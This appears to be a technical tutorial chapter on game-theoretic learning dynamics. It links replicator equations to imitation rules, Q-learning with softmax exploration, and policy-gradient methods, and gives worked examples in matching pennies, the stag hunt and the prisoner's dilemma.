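In a game without states, one step of size α after a batch of K rounds contains about as much noise as K steps of size α/K, so large batches and small steps need similar amounts of data. Small steps follow the differential equation more closely. In matching pennies with rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, the policies spiral slowly outward even with an infinite batch, and a small distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 2,200 updates, or nearly nine cycles. Large batches are more useful in games with several states, because value estimates need time to settle before the policy changes.

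### Overlaying simulated runs on the equation

The check that needs the least computation uses single updates. The agents start from the same policies many times and make one update each time. Their average change, divided by the step size, should match the vector field, the set of arrows that give the direction and speed of the mean dynamics at each point. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by 5 and both agents cooperating half the time, about 1,500 updates reduce the standard error to a tenth of the expected change. A clear mismatch points to a mistake in the derivation or the program, which longer runs won't fix.

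The next check is to plot whole runs over the vector field, counting each update as α units of time. The runs should start from a grid of points that includes some near the edges and near the borders between basins. With a few dozen runs from each point, one can compare their average with the solution and see how far individual runs spread. A further check is to repeat the runs with half the step size and twice as many updates. For Cross learning away from basin borders, this should roughly halve the gap between the average and the solution and reduce the standard deviation between runs by about 30 percent.

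Checking a single step size is not enough, because algorithms with the same limit can differ greatly at finite steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model, an imitation rule, and the multiplicative weights learning algorithm, which multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on its payoff. All three have the replicator equation as their limit, yet they can behave very differently even in symmetric games with two actions.

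| What the runs do | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap stays the same when the step size is halved | The equation is wrong or lacks a term, for example for the uneven updating in Q-learning |
| They follow the right path at the wrong speed | The program rescales rewards or counts time differently |
| They split between two outcomes from one starting point | The point is near the border between two basins |
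| They stop at a pure policy where the arrows lead away | The learner no longer tries the other actions |
| Their cycles widen, but more slowly at smaller steps | Noise or finite steps, as in the outward spirals of multiplicative weights |

Finally, a few runs should last as long as the training the equation is meant to predict, even if that takes far more than 1/α updates. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.01, a comparison over the first 2,500 rounds would show about one cycle and little sign of the drift that later ends the cycling.

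## Imitation rules that produce replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics also arise when agents copy one another instead of learning from their own rewards. In this section's models, each agent uses one strategy until it copies another agent's, and x is the share of the population using a given strategy. People pick up habits this way, and software agents can copy one another's settings or network weights.

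### From copying to the replicator equation

Under proportional imitation, a rule that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos credit to Helbing, an agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent's payoff is higher, the first agent copies that agent's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise it keeps its own strategy.

Suppose two strategies have shares x and 1 − x and average payoffs π₁ and π₂, and let k be the copying probability per unit of payoff advantage. If every agent makes one comparison per round, a share x(1 − x) of all agents use strategy 2 and look at a user of strategy 1. If strategy 1 earns more, a fraction k(π₁ − π₂) of them switch, and nobody switches the other way. Therefore

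change in x = k x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂).

If strategy 2 earns more, agents switch in the other direction and the formula stays the same. The formula is the replicator equation for two types, with k setting the speed. The factor x(1 − x) is now the chance that a user of one strategy looks at a user of the other. With more strategies, strategy i gains k xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) from each strategy j, and summing over j gives k xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), where π̄ is the population's average payoff.

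In the stag hunt, payoffs range from 1 to 4, so k can be at most 1/3. If 80 percent of a population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 3.4 on average and hare hunters earn 3. In one round, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of agents are hare hunters who look at a stag hunter, and they switch with probability 0.4/3, so the share of stag hunters rises by 0.0213.

Agents usually see the payoff from a single encounter, not an average. A stag hunter gets 4 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, so a hare hunter who looks at a stag hunter switches with probability 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.267. A stag hunter who looks at a hare hunter now switches too, with probability 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133. The difference between these probabilities is also about 0.133, so the net change is 0.16 × 0.133 ≈ 0.0213, as before. More agents switch than when they see average payoffs, but the extra switches in the two directions cancel on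 average.

This imitation rule produces replicator dynamics only if the two payoffs being compared come from separate encounters. If agents compare themselves with the opponent they have just played, every stag hunter who faces a hare hunter sees that the opponent earned 3 while it earned 1. Hare then takes over even if 99 percent of the population starts with stag.

### Why a poorly informed agent should imitate this way

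Schlag (1998) derived proportional imitation from what an agent with little information would want from a rule, in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* The working-paper version (Schlag, 1996) considers a finite population in which everyone repeatedly chooses from the same actions. Each action's payoff is drawn from a fixed distribution. Agents don't know the distributions, but they know the lowest and highest possible payoffs. After each round, an agent sees the action and payoff of one other agent, and for any two agents A and B, A is as likely to see B as B is to see A. Agents forget earlier rounds.

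Schlag looks for rules that never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever the others do. This is the expected payoff of a newcomer who takes the place and current action of a random member of the population. Such a rule must be imitative, because an action that the agent has not observed might always yield the lowest possible payoff. When users of two different actions observe each other, the one whose action has the higher expected payoff must not be more likely to switch.

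Agents see realised payoffs, not expected ones, so this condition must hold for every possible lottery. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with some probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 30 percent, both have an expected payoff of 3. Just above 30 percent, net switching must not favour the safe action, and just below it must not favour the risky one, so at exactly 30 percent it must be zero. The risky action is ahead by 7 in 30 percent of cases, and the safe action is ahead by 3 in the other 70 percent. For these to cancel, a payoff difference of 7 must produce 7/3 times as much net switching as a difference of 3. The same argument for other payoffs shows that net switching must be proportional to the payoff difference.

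A higher switching rate k improves payoffs faster, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the best k is 1 divided by the range of possible payoffs. Of the several rules that achieve this rate, proportional imitation is the only one under which agents never copy somebody who did worse, and it involves the least switching.

The simpler rule of copying anyone who did better fails Schlag's test. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, while a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4. The safe action does better in 60 percent of comparisons, so the population drifts to it despite its lower expected payoff. Under proportional imitation, users of the safe action who observe a user of the risky one switch with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and switches in the other direction have probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the risky action spreads.

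Schlag extends the result to games between two populations. If the populations are large enough, they follow a discrete version of the two-population replicator equation for any fixed number of rounds. In a game, however, the rule improves payoffs only against the opponents' present behaviour, so agents who all follow it still end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

The argument also depends on the agents having little information. Schlag notes that if they could see the expected payoffs of both actions, it would be best to copy whenever the other action's expected payoff was higher. With full information, it would be best to play a best response. If agents see two others instead of one, no single rule is best in every situation. Schlag's follow-up, *Which one should I imitate?*, proposes a modified rule for that case, under which the speed of the replicator equation can vary with the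 state of the population.

### Copying out of dissatisfaction

An agent can achieve Schlag's best rate without seeing what others earn. It copies a randomly chosen agent with a probability equal to the gap between the highest possible payoff and its own, divided by the payoff range. In the stag hunt with 80 percent stag hunters, hare hunters copy with probability 1/3 and stag hunters with an average probability of 0.2. The share of stag hunters rises by 0.16 × (1/3 − 0.2) = 0.0213, as before. But 8.5 percent of agents change strategy in the round, compared with 6.4 percent under proportional imitation with single payoffs.

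A dissatisfied Cross learner drifts towards an even mixture of actions. This drift does not occur when a dissatisfied agent instead copies a random member of the population, because a common strategy then loses many users but also gains many. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists a third rule that leads to the replicator equation, imitation of success, in which the probability of copying another agent rises with that agent's payoff and does not depend on the copier's own.

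The choice between these rules can matter in the very long run. In the *Online Appendix to "Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents"* (Sandholm, 2012), hunting hare always earns 2, while hunting boar earns 3 with a partner who does the same and 1 otherwise. A few agents never change strategy, so neither strategy dies out. Under the replicator equation, the two outcomes have equal basins of attraction. Yet a large population whose agents imitate success spends nearly all its time hunting hare, while one whose agents imitate out of dissatisfaction spends nearly all its time hunting boar. The mean dynamics depend on the difference between the two switching probabilities, but the chance of a rare shift between outcomes depends on their ratio.

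### Rules that lead to other equations

The table gives the dynamics for two strategies when the first currently earns d more on average than the second. It leaves out constant factors that only change the speed.

| Rule | Rate of change of x |
|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | x(1 − x)d |
| Copy only the strategy that is currently best | x(1 − x) if d > 0, −x(1 − x) if d < 0 |
| Copy with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−β × advantage)), the Fermi rule | x(1 − x) tanh(βd/2) |
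| Pick a strategy from a full list and switch in proportion to its advantage (Smith dynamics) | (1 − x)d if d > 0, xd if d < 0 |
| Switch to the best response | 1 − x if d > 0, −x if d < 0 |
| Choose by softmax at temperature T (logit dynamics) | 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)) − x |

The Fermi rule is common in current models, such as the one in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025). When β is small, the rule is close to proportional imitation.

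With two strategies, all the rules except softmax move the population in the same direction as the replicator equation, so they have the same basins of attraction. Under the Smith, best-response and softmax rules, however, agents can take up a strategy that nobody is using. Softmax also changes the rest points. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temperature of 1, about 23 percent of agents still cooperate in the long run. Softmax differs from the replicator equation in these ways when agents apply it to current payoffs, but it leads to the replicator equation when they apply it to running totals of past payoffs.

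The basins can change even with two strategies if agents compare single payoffs. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies agents who copy anyone who did better in the latest round. In one example, a strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 otherwise, while the alternative always earns 3. Under the replicator equation, the first strategy spreads once its share exceeds 0.3. Under Loginov's rule, it needs a share above 0.5, because below that most of its users have just earned 0.

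In the stag hunt, the same rule lowers the threshold for stag from 2/3 to 1/2, which makes the better outcome easier to reach. With the Fermi rule, single payoffs and β = 1, the threshold is about 0.62. A modeller who uses average payoffs for agents that respond to single payoffs can therefore predict the wrong outcome in either direction.

The way agents find someone to copy also affects the dynamics. Mertikopoulos and Viossat consider agents who look a second time if the first agent they meet uses their own strategy, and who then imitate success. Users of a common strategy more often look a second time, so they are more likely to find an alternative, which favours rare strategies. With two strategies, one that always earns 20 percent less than the other then keeps a third of the population, although it would die out under the replicator equation. If agents switch only to strategies with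 higher payoffs, the worse of two strategies cannot survive, but Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that a strategy that always earns less than another can survive in larger games whose dynamics cycle.

### A small chance of using another rule

*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) combines two imitation rules in one population. An agent revising its strategy looks at a random agent. With probability p it imitates success, a rule that on its own gives replicator dynamics. Otherwise it copies the other agent only if that agent uses the currently best action. The game has five actions, whose payoffs depend on a large number N.

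| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Ruinous | −N² |
| Exploitative | N against ruinous, otherwise 0 |
| Bold | ln N, but N less against moderate or safe |
| Moderate | About 1 against moderate or safe, otherwise 0 |
| Safe | About 1 |

As N grows, almost all starting points lead to the bold action if agents only copy the best, to the moderate action if they only imitate success, and to the safe action if they mix the two rules in any fixed proportion.

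At first the exploitative action is best. Agents who copy only the best action switch to it from every other action at the same rate, so few moderate and safe users remain, and bold becomes the best action. Under replicator dynamics, ruinous users lower the average payoff so much that every other action becomes more common. Moderate and safe users then keep bold's payoff low, and moderate eventually takes over because it does slightly better against itself. In the mixed population, enough moderate and safe users survive to limit bold's spread. When the ruinous action has nearly disappeared, safe is the best action because it still earns about 1 against exploitative users, and copying the best action entrenches it.

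A small chance of copying the best is enough because imitation of success is very slow in this game. The copying probability is scaled to a payoff range of about N², so with N = 100 a payoff difference of 1 changes it by only about 0.0001. A 1 percent chance of copying the best easily outweighs this effect. The result is much less practical when agents imitate success only 10 percent of the time, because one condition in Golman's proof then requires N to exceed about 3 × 10¹⁵. The game is an extreme case, but it gives a reason to repeat simulations with a few percent of agents using a different rule, especially if some actions have very bad payoffs.

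### From convergence to chaos at larger steps

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos used a two-action game to show how rules with the same limit differ at larger steps. In this game, agents earn more from an action when fewer others choose it. An agent earns nothing if its opponent chooses the same action. Otherwise it earns p for the first action and 1 − p for the second, so in equilibrium a share p of agents chooses the first. Under the replicator equation, the population always converges to this equilibrium if both actions are present at the start.

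Take p = 0.5, a starting share of 0.6, and a step size of 10, which multiplies all payoffs in each update.

| Rule | Share after one step | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Biological reproduction | 0.53 | Settles at 0.5 |
| Proportional imitation | 0.36 | Alternates between 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.36 | Alternates between 0.14 and 0.86 |

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that reproduction leads to the equilibrium at any step size. The other two rules are certain to do so only up to a step size of 2/(p(1 − p)), which is 8 for p = 0.5. Above that, proportional imitation still converges at every step size for which the model makes sense if p is below 1/3 or above 2/3. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the equilibrium becomes unstable. For p between about 0.44 and 0.56, the largest steps lead to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting share grow until prediction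 becomes impossible. Multiplicative weights becomes chaotic at large enough steps for every p except 0.5.

If agents actually copy one another, each making one comparison per step and copying with a probability of at most 1, the step size in this game cannot exceed 2. A step size above 8 would require agents to make more than four comparisons before their information about payoffs is updated. Instability is therefore a realistic concern mainly when agents revise often but see new payoffs rarely. Stability also depends on the exact imitation rule. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) showed that for every game of this type, some modified version of proportional imitation becomes chaotic at large steps.

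### What to find out about real agents

Applying an imitation model requires knowing what agents copy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants who can tell one another their setup (which language model they use and what general attitude they asked it to take) but not the strategy the model follows. A user who copies a successful setup may therefore get a different strategy. The types in the replicator equation should here be the setups, each with the average payoff of the strategies it produces.

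One also needs to know how often agents try actions they have not observed. Schlag cites an experiment by Malawski in which over 30 percent of people who switched chose an action other than the one they had just observed. These models also leave out any resources that copying uses. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents had to divide a fixed budget of text between learning from peers and acting. When the agents chose the division themselves, they did no better than independent learners with the same budget.

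Data on population shares cannot show which rule agents use. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of language models can match the overall level of human cooperation while individual agents behave differently from people. A better approach is to record both agents' strategies and payoffs at each decision, and whether the observer switched. For each pair of strategies, one can then plot net switching against the payoff difference. Proportional imitation, imitation of success and copying out of dissatisfaction all give a straight line through zero. A curve that flattens at large differences suggests the Fermi rule, and a jump at zero suggests copying anyone who did better.

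If the line is flat, copying does not depend on payoffs, and shares change only by chance. Some language models may be close to this. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 agents search a grid for high payoffs while each saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. How well a neighbour had done had little effect on whether the language models copied it. An imitation model fitted only to how often these agents copy would therefore overestimate how fast better strategies spread.

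## Modelling Q-learning as selection with an entropy term

Cross learners change their policies directly. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement-learning algorithms, works in two stages: the agent estimates what each action is worth and then turns its estimates into a policy. In a game without states, an agent that plays action i and receives reward r makes the update

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ),

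where Qᵢ is its estimate for that action and α is the step size. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 2 rises to 2.2 after a reward of 4. Softmax then gives the policy,

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σ exp(Qⱼ/T),

with the sum over all actions j. The temperature T sets how randomly the agent chooses. With estimates of 3 and 2, the better action has probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and more than 0.9999 at 0.1.

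### From estimates to an equation for the policy

Suppose for now that all the estimates move at once, each towards the expected reward Rᵢ of its action, so that dQᵢ/dt = α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). Under softmax, ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) equals (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T. It therefore changes at the rate

α[(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/T − ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)],

which no longer contains the estimates. Averaging over all actions j, weighted by their probabilities, gives the mean dynamics:

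dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) xᵢ [Rᵢ − Σ xⱼRⱼ] − α xᵢ [ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ].

The first part is the replicator equation, sped up by a factor of 1/T. The second is the entropy term. Entropy, −Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ, measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and this term pushes the policy towards an even mixture. With two actions, the whole equation becomes

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[(R₁ − R₂)/T − ln(x/(1 − x))].

When the first action has probability 0.9, for example, the logarithm is about 2.2, so that probability keeps rising only if the action earns at least 2.2T more than the other.

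Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, interpreted the two parts as selection and mutation. The comparison with mutation is only an analogy, since the entropy term is zero for an action with probability zero and so can't introduce that action, as mutation could. Softmax never gives an action zero probability, however. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, notes that the term has no direct counterpart in population biology.

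The origin of the entropy term is clearer in a slightly earlier derivation, *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002). It models agents that add up the rewards of each action but lose a fixed fraction of the total at every update. The resulting equation has the same form, and the temperature is the rate of memory loss divided by the agent's sensitivity to what it remembers. If the agents forget nothing, the entropy term disappears, leaving the replicator equation, and small advantages accumulate without limit. Forgetting keeps these advantages finite, so the policy stays partly random.

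### Where the learners settle

If all probabilities are positive, the policy stops moving only when ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/T for every pair of actions. This means that

xᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(Rⱼ/T).

When every agent's policy satisfies this condition, the policies form a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model players who make mistakes, but less often make mistakes that lose more payoff. This equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that the learners also follow the ordinary replicator equation in a modified game, where each agent's payoff includes a bonus of T times the entropy of its policy.

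In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 1 + y less than defecting if the partner cooperates with probability y. When both agents cooperate with the same probability x, the condition is

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −(1 + x)/T.

At a temperature of 1 the solution is about 0.227, the same as under logit dynamics, and at 0.5 it is about 0.100. Each agent earns 1.63 on average at the higher temperature and 1.29 at the lower, compared with 1 for mutual defection, although either agent would gain by defecting more often. This cooperation comes only from random choice, which leaves open whether Q-learners can sustain cooperation in other ways.

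The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the payoffs by 5 while leaving the temperature at 1 raises cooperation from 0.227 to 0.429, because this has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 5.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) proved in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that two agents with two actions each converge to a rest point at any positive temperature. They plot each policy by its log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). In these coordinates, any region of starting points shrinks in area as it moves. The region inside a closed orbit would keep the same area, so closed orbits cannot exist.

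In matching pennies, the closed orbits of the replicator equation therefore become inward spirals. If both agents have temperature T, each turn near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by exp(−4πT). The distance shrinks by 72 percent per turn at T = 0.1 but only 12 percent at T = 0.01, where a short run could easily be too short to show the convergence. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier study mistook this kind of slow convergence for permanent cycling.

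### Why ordinary Q-learning departs from the equation

In the derivation, the learner updates all its estimates at once, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just played. Since it plays action i with probability xᵢ, the expected change in Qᵢ is αxᵢ(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), so the estimates for rarely played actions change slowly. The rest points stay the same, because each estimate still stops changing only when it equals the expected reward. The paths and speeds change, which may also change the basins of attraction.

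Suppose that early in a run of the stag hunt, an agent estimates the value of hunting stag at 1 and hare at 2. At a temperature of 0.5, it hunts stag with probability 0.119. Its partner now always hunts stag, so the agent's reward is 4 for stag and 3 for hare. With a step size of 0.1, the expected changes are as follows.

| Updating rule | Change in stag estimate | Change in hare estimate | New probability of stag |
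|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates at once | +0.300 | +0.100 | 0.168 |
| Only the action played | +0.036 | +0.088 | 0.109 |

The ordinary learner moves away from the better action because it corrects its estimate of hare more often. If its estimates were 3.5 and 4.5, its policy would be the same, but the same calculation would raise the probability of stag to 0.151. No equation that contains only the policies can describe both cases. One can test whether this matters in a program by adding the same constant to all of an agent's estimates and checking whether the expected policy change differs.

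Kaisers and Tuyls proposed a correction in 2010, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Bloembergen and colleagues describe. The agent divides the step size by the probability of the action it has played:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ)(r − Qᵢ).

The agent makes this update with probability xᵢ, so the expected change is xᵢ × (α/xᵢ)(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) = α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), as in the derivation. In his thesis, *Learning against Learning*, Kaisers (2012) argues that the idealised dynamics are preferable to those of ordinary Q-learning, not just easier to analyse. He proves that in games with two agents and two actions, the corrected learners converge to points whose distance from Nash equilibria depends on how much the agents explore.

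The correction becomes impractical when a probability is close to zero. With a step size of 0.01 and an action probability of 0.001, the effective step is 0.01/0.001 = 10, so a single reward of 3 moves an estimate from 2 to 12. To avoid overshooting, the step size must be no larger than the smallest probability. In the prisoner's dilemma at a temperature of 0.1, the agents end up cooperating with probability 0.000045, so learning would have to be extremely slow. A program can cap the effective step at 1, but actions with probabilities below the step size then update too slowly again.

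*Addressing the Policy-bias of Q-learning by Repeating Updates* (Abdallah and Kaisers, 2013) instead repeats an ordinary update a number of times inversely proportional to the action's probability. In the example, 1,000 repetitions bring the estimate almost exactly to 3. This method cannot overshoot, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on the latest reward, which may be unrepresentative.

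Sato and Crutchfield, like Kianercy and Galstyan, avoid the mismatch by assuming that agents update every action from its average reward after a large batch of rounds. This also requires many rounds when some actions are rare. An action with probability 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of not occurring in a batch of 1,000 rounds.

### How temperature changes the number of outcomes

Raising the temperature can also remove outcomes altogether. In the stag hunt, stag earns 3y − 2 more than hare if the partner hunts stag with probability y. Both agents have the same policy at every rest point if they share a temperature, so the rest points are the solutions of

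ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/T.

The table gives the probability of hunting stag at each of them.

| Temperature | Hare outcome (stable) | Unstable point between them | Stag outcome (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | below 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.003 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | none | none |

As the temperature rises, the stag outcome and the unstable point approach each other. They meet at a probability of 0.88 when the temperature is about 0.321, and neither exists above that temperature. This is a saddle-node bifurcation. Agents that still hunt stag almost nine times out of ten just below the critical temperature end up almost always hunting hare just above it.

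Lowering the temperature does not undo the change, because the hare outcome remains stable at every lower temperature. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated this with a similar stag hunt, raising exploration from a low level and then reducing it to zero. The agents began near mutual stag hunting and ended at mutual hare hunting. A single agent can cause the switch by exploring so much that it hunts stag less than two thirds of the time. Its partner then does better with hare, and once the exploring stops, hare is the first agent's better reply too.

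Exploration favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is the one whose action does better against a partner choosing at random. Hare is risk-dominant here because it earns 3 against such a partner, while stag earns 2.5. The same burst of exploration moves agents from the worse equilibrium to the better one in a coordination game where the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. If the agents want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, the outcome can depend on when and how much each explores.

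The switch can also be gradual. If two agents each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. As the temperature rises, their two stable outcomes move towards choosing both actions equally often and merge at a temperature of 0.5. This is the cusp point in Kianercy and Galstyan's classification.

Temperature can create an outcome that does not correspond to any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the row agent earns 0.1 + y more from its first action than from its second, where y is the probability that the column agent plays its first action. The column agent prefers its first action only if the row agent plays its first action with probability above 0.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents play their first action.

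Now suppose the column agent hardly explores, but the row agent has a temperature of 0.5. If the column agent plays its first action, the row agent plays its own first action with probability 0.90, and neither has reason to change. If the column agent plays its second action, the row agent plays its first action with probability 0.55, and the column agent stays with its second action. Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas show that both outcomes are stable when the row agent's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79. Below that range, only the first outcome, which is near the Nash equilibrium, remains. Above it, only the second remains.

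A developer who tunes exploration should therefore train once while gradually raising the temperature and again while gradually lowering it, starting each stage from the policies learned in the previous one. If the two runs reach different policies at the same temperature, the game has more than one stable outcome at that temperature, and the final temperature alone does not determine the result.

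### Cycles and chaos

The shrinking-area argument rules out cycles only when two numbers describe the whole state. If two agents have three actions each, describing the state takes four numbers, and cycles and chaos are possible in four dimensions even when volume shrinks.

Sato and Crutchfield modelled two agents learning to play rock-paper-scissors. A win was worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie a different amount to each agent. When neither agent forgot anything and a tie was worth 0.5 to one and −0.5 to the other, some starting points led to regular orbits and others to chaos. They then made both agents forget 1 percent of their memory per update and kept the first agent's tie payoff at 0.5. The policies settled into a repeating cycle when the other agent's tie payoff was 0.025 and became chaotic when it was −0.365. Chaos occurred over a substantial part of the range of tie payoffs.

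A higher temperature can stop the cycling and chaos. Choosing all three actions equally often is a rest point at every temperature, and a linear stability calculation shows that nearby policies converge to it when the temperature is above about 0.087 in the game that cycled and 0.022 in the one that became chaotic. These thresholds apply only to small deviations, so a run that starts far from the rest point could behave differently.

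In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player to find out how common such behaviour is. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 in zero-sum games to 0 for unrelated payoffs. They fixed the sensitivity at 0.01, varied the rate of forgetting, and averaged over at least ten games at each setting. Learning tended to converge when Γ was near −1 and agents forgot quickly, but not when Γ was near 0 and memory was long.

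The most complicated chaos appeared at a Γ of about −0.6 with very long memory. In that region, payoffs had quiet periods and sudden bursts of change, which Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm, because behaviour with so many degrees of freedom would take an unreasonable amount of data to predict. Their simulations do not establish this, since they covered only one family of learners.

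The simulated agents also updated every action at every step, whether or not they played it. In the most chaotic example, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rose again. An agent that learns only from the actions it plays would never try such an action, so it could not follow this path. Galla and Farmer's results therefore apply most directly to agents that can work out what their other actions would have earned.

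### Convergence with many agents

Potential games avoid these problems whatever the number of agents. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever one agent improves its own payoff by changing its action. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that learners following the Q-learning equation in these games converge to the set of quantal response equilibria, even if their temperatures differ.

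They also simulated a two-player potential game with ten actions each and random payoffs, starting one run near each of the 100 pure combinations of actions. The runs first settled at different local optima. After the agents raised their temperatures and lowered them again, all the runs reached the same optimum, which was the best one in this game.

In random games, more players make convergence less likely. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2016) extended the two-player experiments and found complex behaviour more often as the number of players grew. This behaviour was usually many separate rest points when the players' payoffs were positively correlated, and cycles or chaos when they were negatively correlated.

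In those games, every player affects every other. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. If all linked pairs play the same game and every agent's temperature exceeds δρ, learning converges from any starting point to a unique quantal response equilibrium. Here δ measures how closely the interests of linked agents align, and is zero if each pair plays a zero-sum game. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, ρ equals that number.

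The simulations used up to 200 agents and 4,000 updates per run. In a network version of rock-paper-scissors where each possible link existed with probability 0.05, temperatures below 2 were enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents. When the probability was 0.75, convergence could fail with as few as 25 agents.

Part of this effect comes from adding up rewards over neighbours. An agent with 50 neighbours has larger rewards than one with 5, so the same temperature produces less exploration. If agents instead received their average reward per neighbour, the temperature required by the guarantee would not depend on the number of links in a network where every agent has equally many. The guarantee can also require a much higher temperature than necessary. For two agents in the stag hunt, it requires a temperature above 11.1, although there is only one rest point from about 0.32 upwards.

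When there are many agents, learning can behave in complicated ways even if each agent has only two actions. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) analyses large groups in which each agent chooses one of two actions and plays it against everyone else, with random payoffs for each pair. Depending on how quickly agents forget and how competitive the game is, learning reaches a unique rest point, has many possible rest points, or never settles.

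When neither action has a built-in advantage, choosing at random is always a rest point. Let σ be the standard deviation, across agents, of one action's total advantage when everyone else plays their first action. A linear stability calculation for very large groups shows that random play attracts nearby policies above a temperature of σ if the interests of each pair coincide, above σ/2 if they are unrelated, and at any positive temperature if they are opposed. If random play is the only rest point, agents that converge have learned nothing about which action to prefer, so a report that many agents converged should also give their final policies and payoffs. Chan and Galla find that built-in advantages change the stable state, so results from the unbiased game may not hold when such advantages exist.

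## Modelling policy gradients

Unlike Q-learning, policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on whether the method adjusts the probabilities themselves or, as with most neural networks, the logits, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The two choices have different mean dynamics, and neither gives exactly the replicator equation.

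### Gradient ascent on the probabilities

Take two agents with two actions each, and let x and y again be their probabilities of playing the first action. Let g be the row agent's expected payoff from its first action minus that from its second. A small increase in x raises the agent's expected payoff by g times the increase, so g is its gradient. If h is the column agent's gradient, infinitesimal gradient ascent is

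dx/dt = g, dy/dt = h.

Once an agent's policy reaches 0 or 1, it stays there as long as its gradient points outside the range. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first presented in 2000) analyses this equation for agents that know their own payoffs and can see each other's policies.

The row agent's gradient depends only on y. It changes by u = a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂ as y goes from 0 to 1, and the column agent's gradient changes by a corresponding amount u′ as x goes from 0 to 1. The sign of the product uu′ determines the behaviour.

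| Product uu′ | What the policies do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | One agent's gradient is constant, so that agent moves to a pure policy, and the other then does the same | Games where one agent's gain from switching actions never depends on the other agent |
| Positive | From nearly all starting points, they converge to an equilibrium on the edge of the square | Prisoner's dilemma (1), stag hunt (9) |
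| Negative | They move round ellipses if the mixed equilibrium is inside the square, and otherwise converge | Matching pennies (−4) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that start by cooperating half the time reach full defection at time 0.41. Under the replicator equation, they would approach full defection but never reach it.

In matching pennies, the ellipses are circles. Policies that start at x = 0.7 and y = 0.5 circle the equilibrium forever at a distance of 0.2. If they start in a corner, they move along an edge to its midpoint and then follow the circle that touches all four edges.

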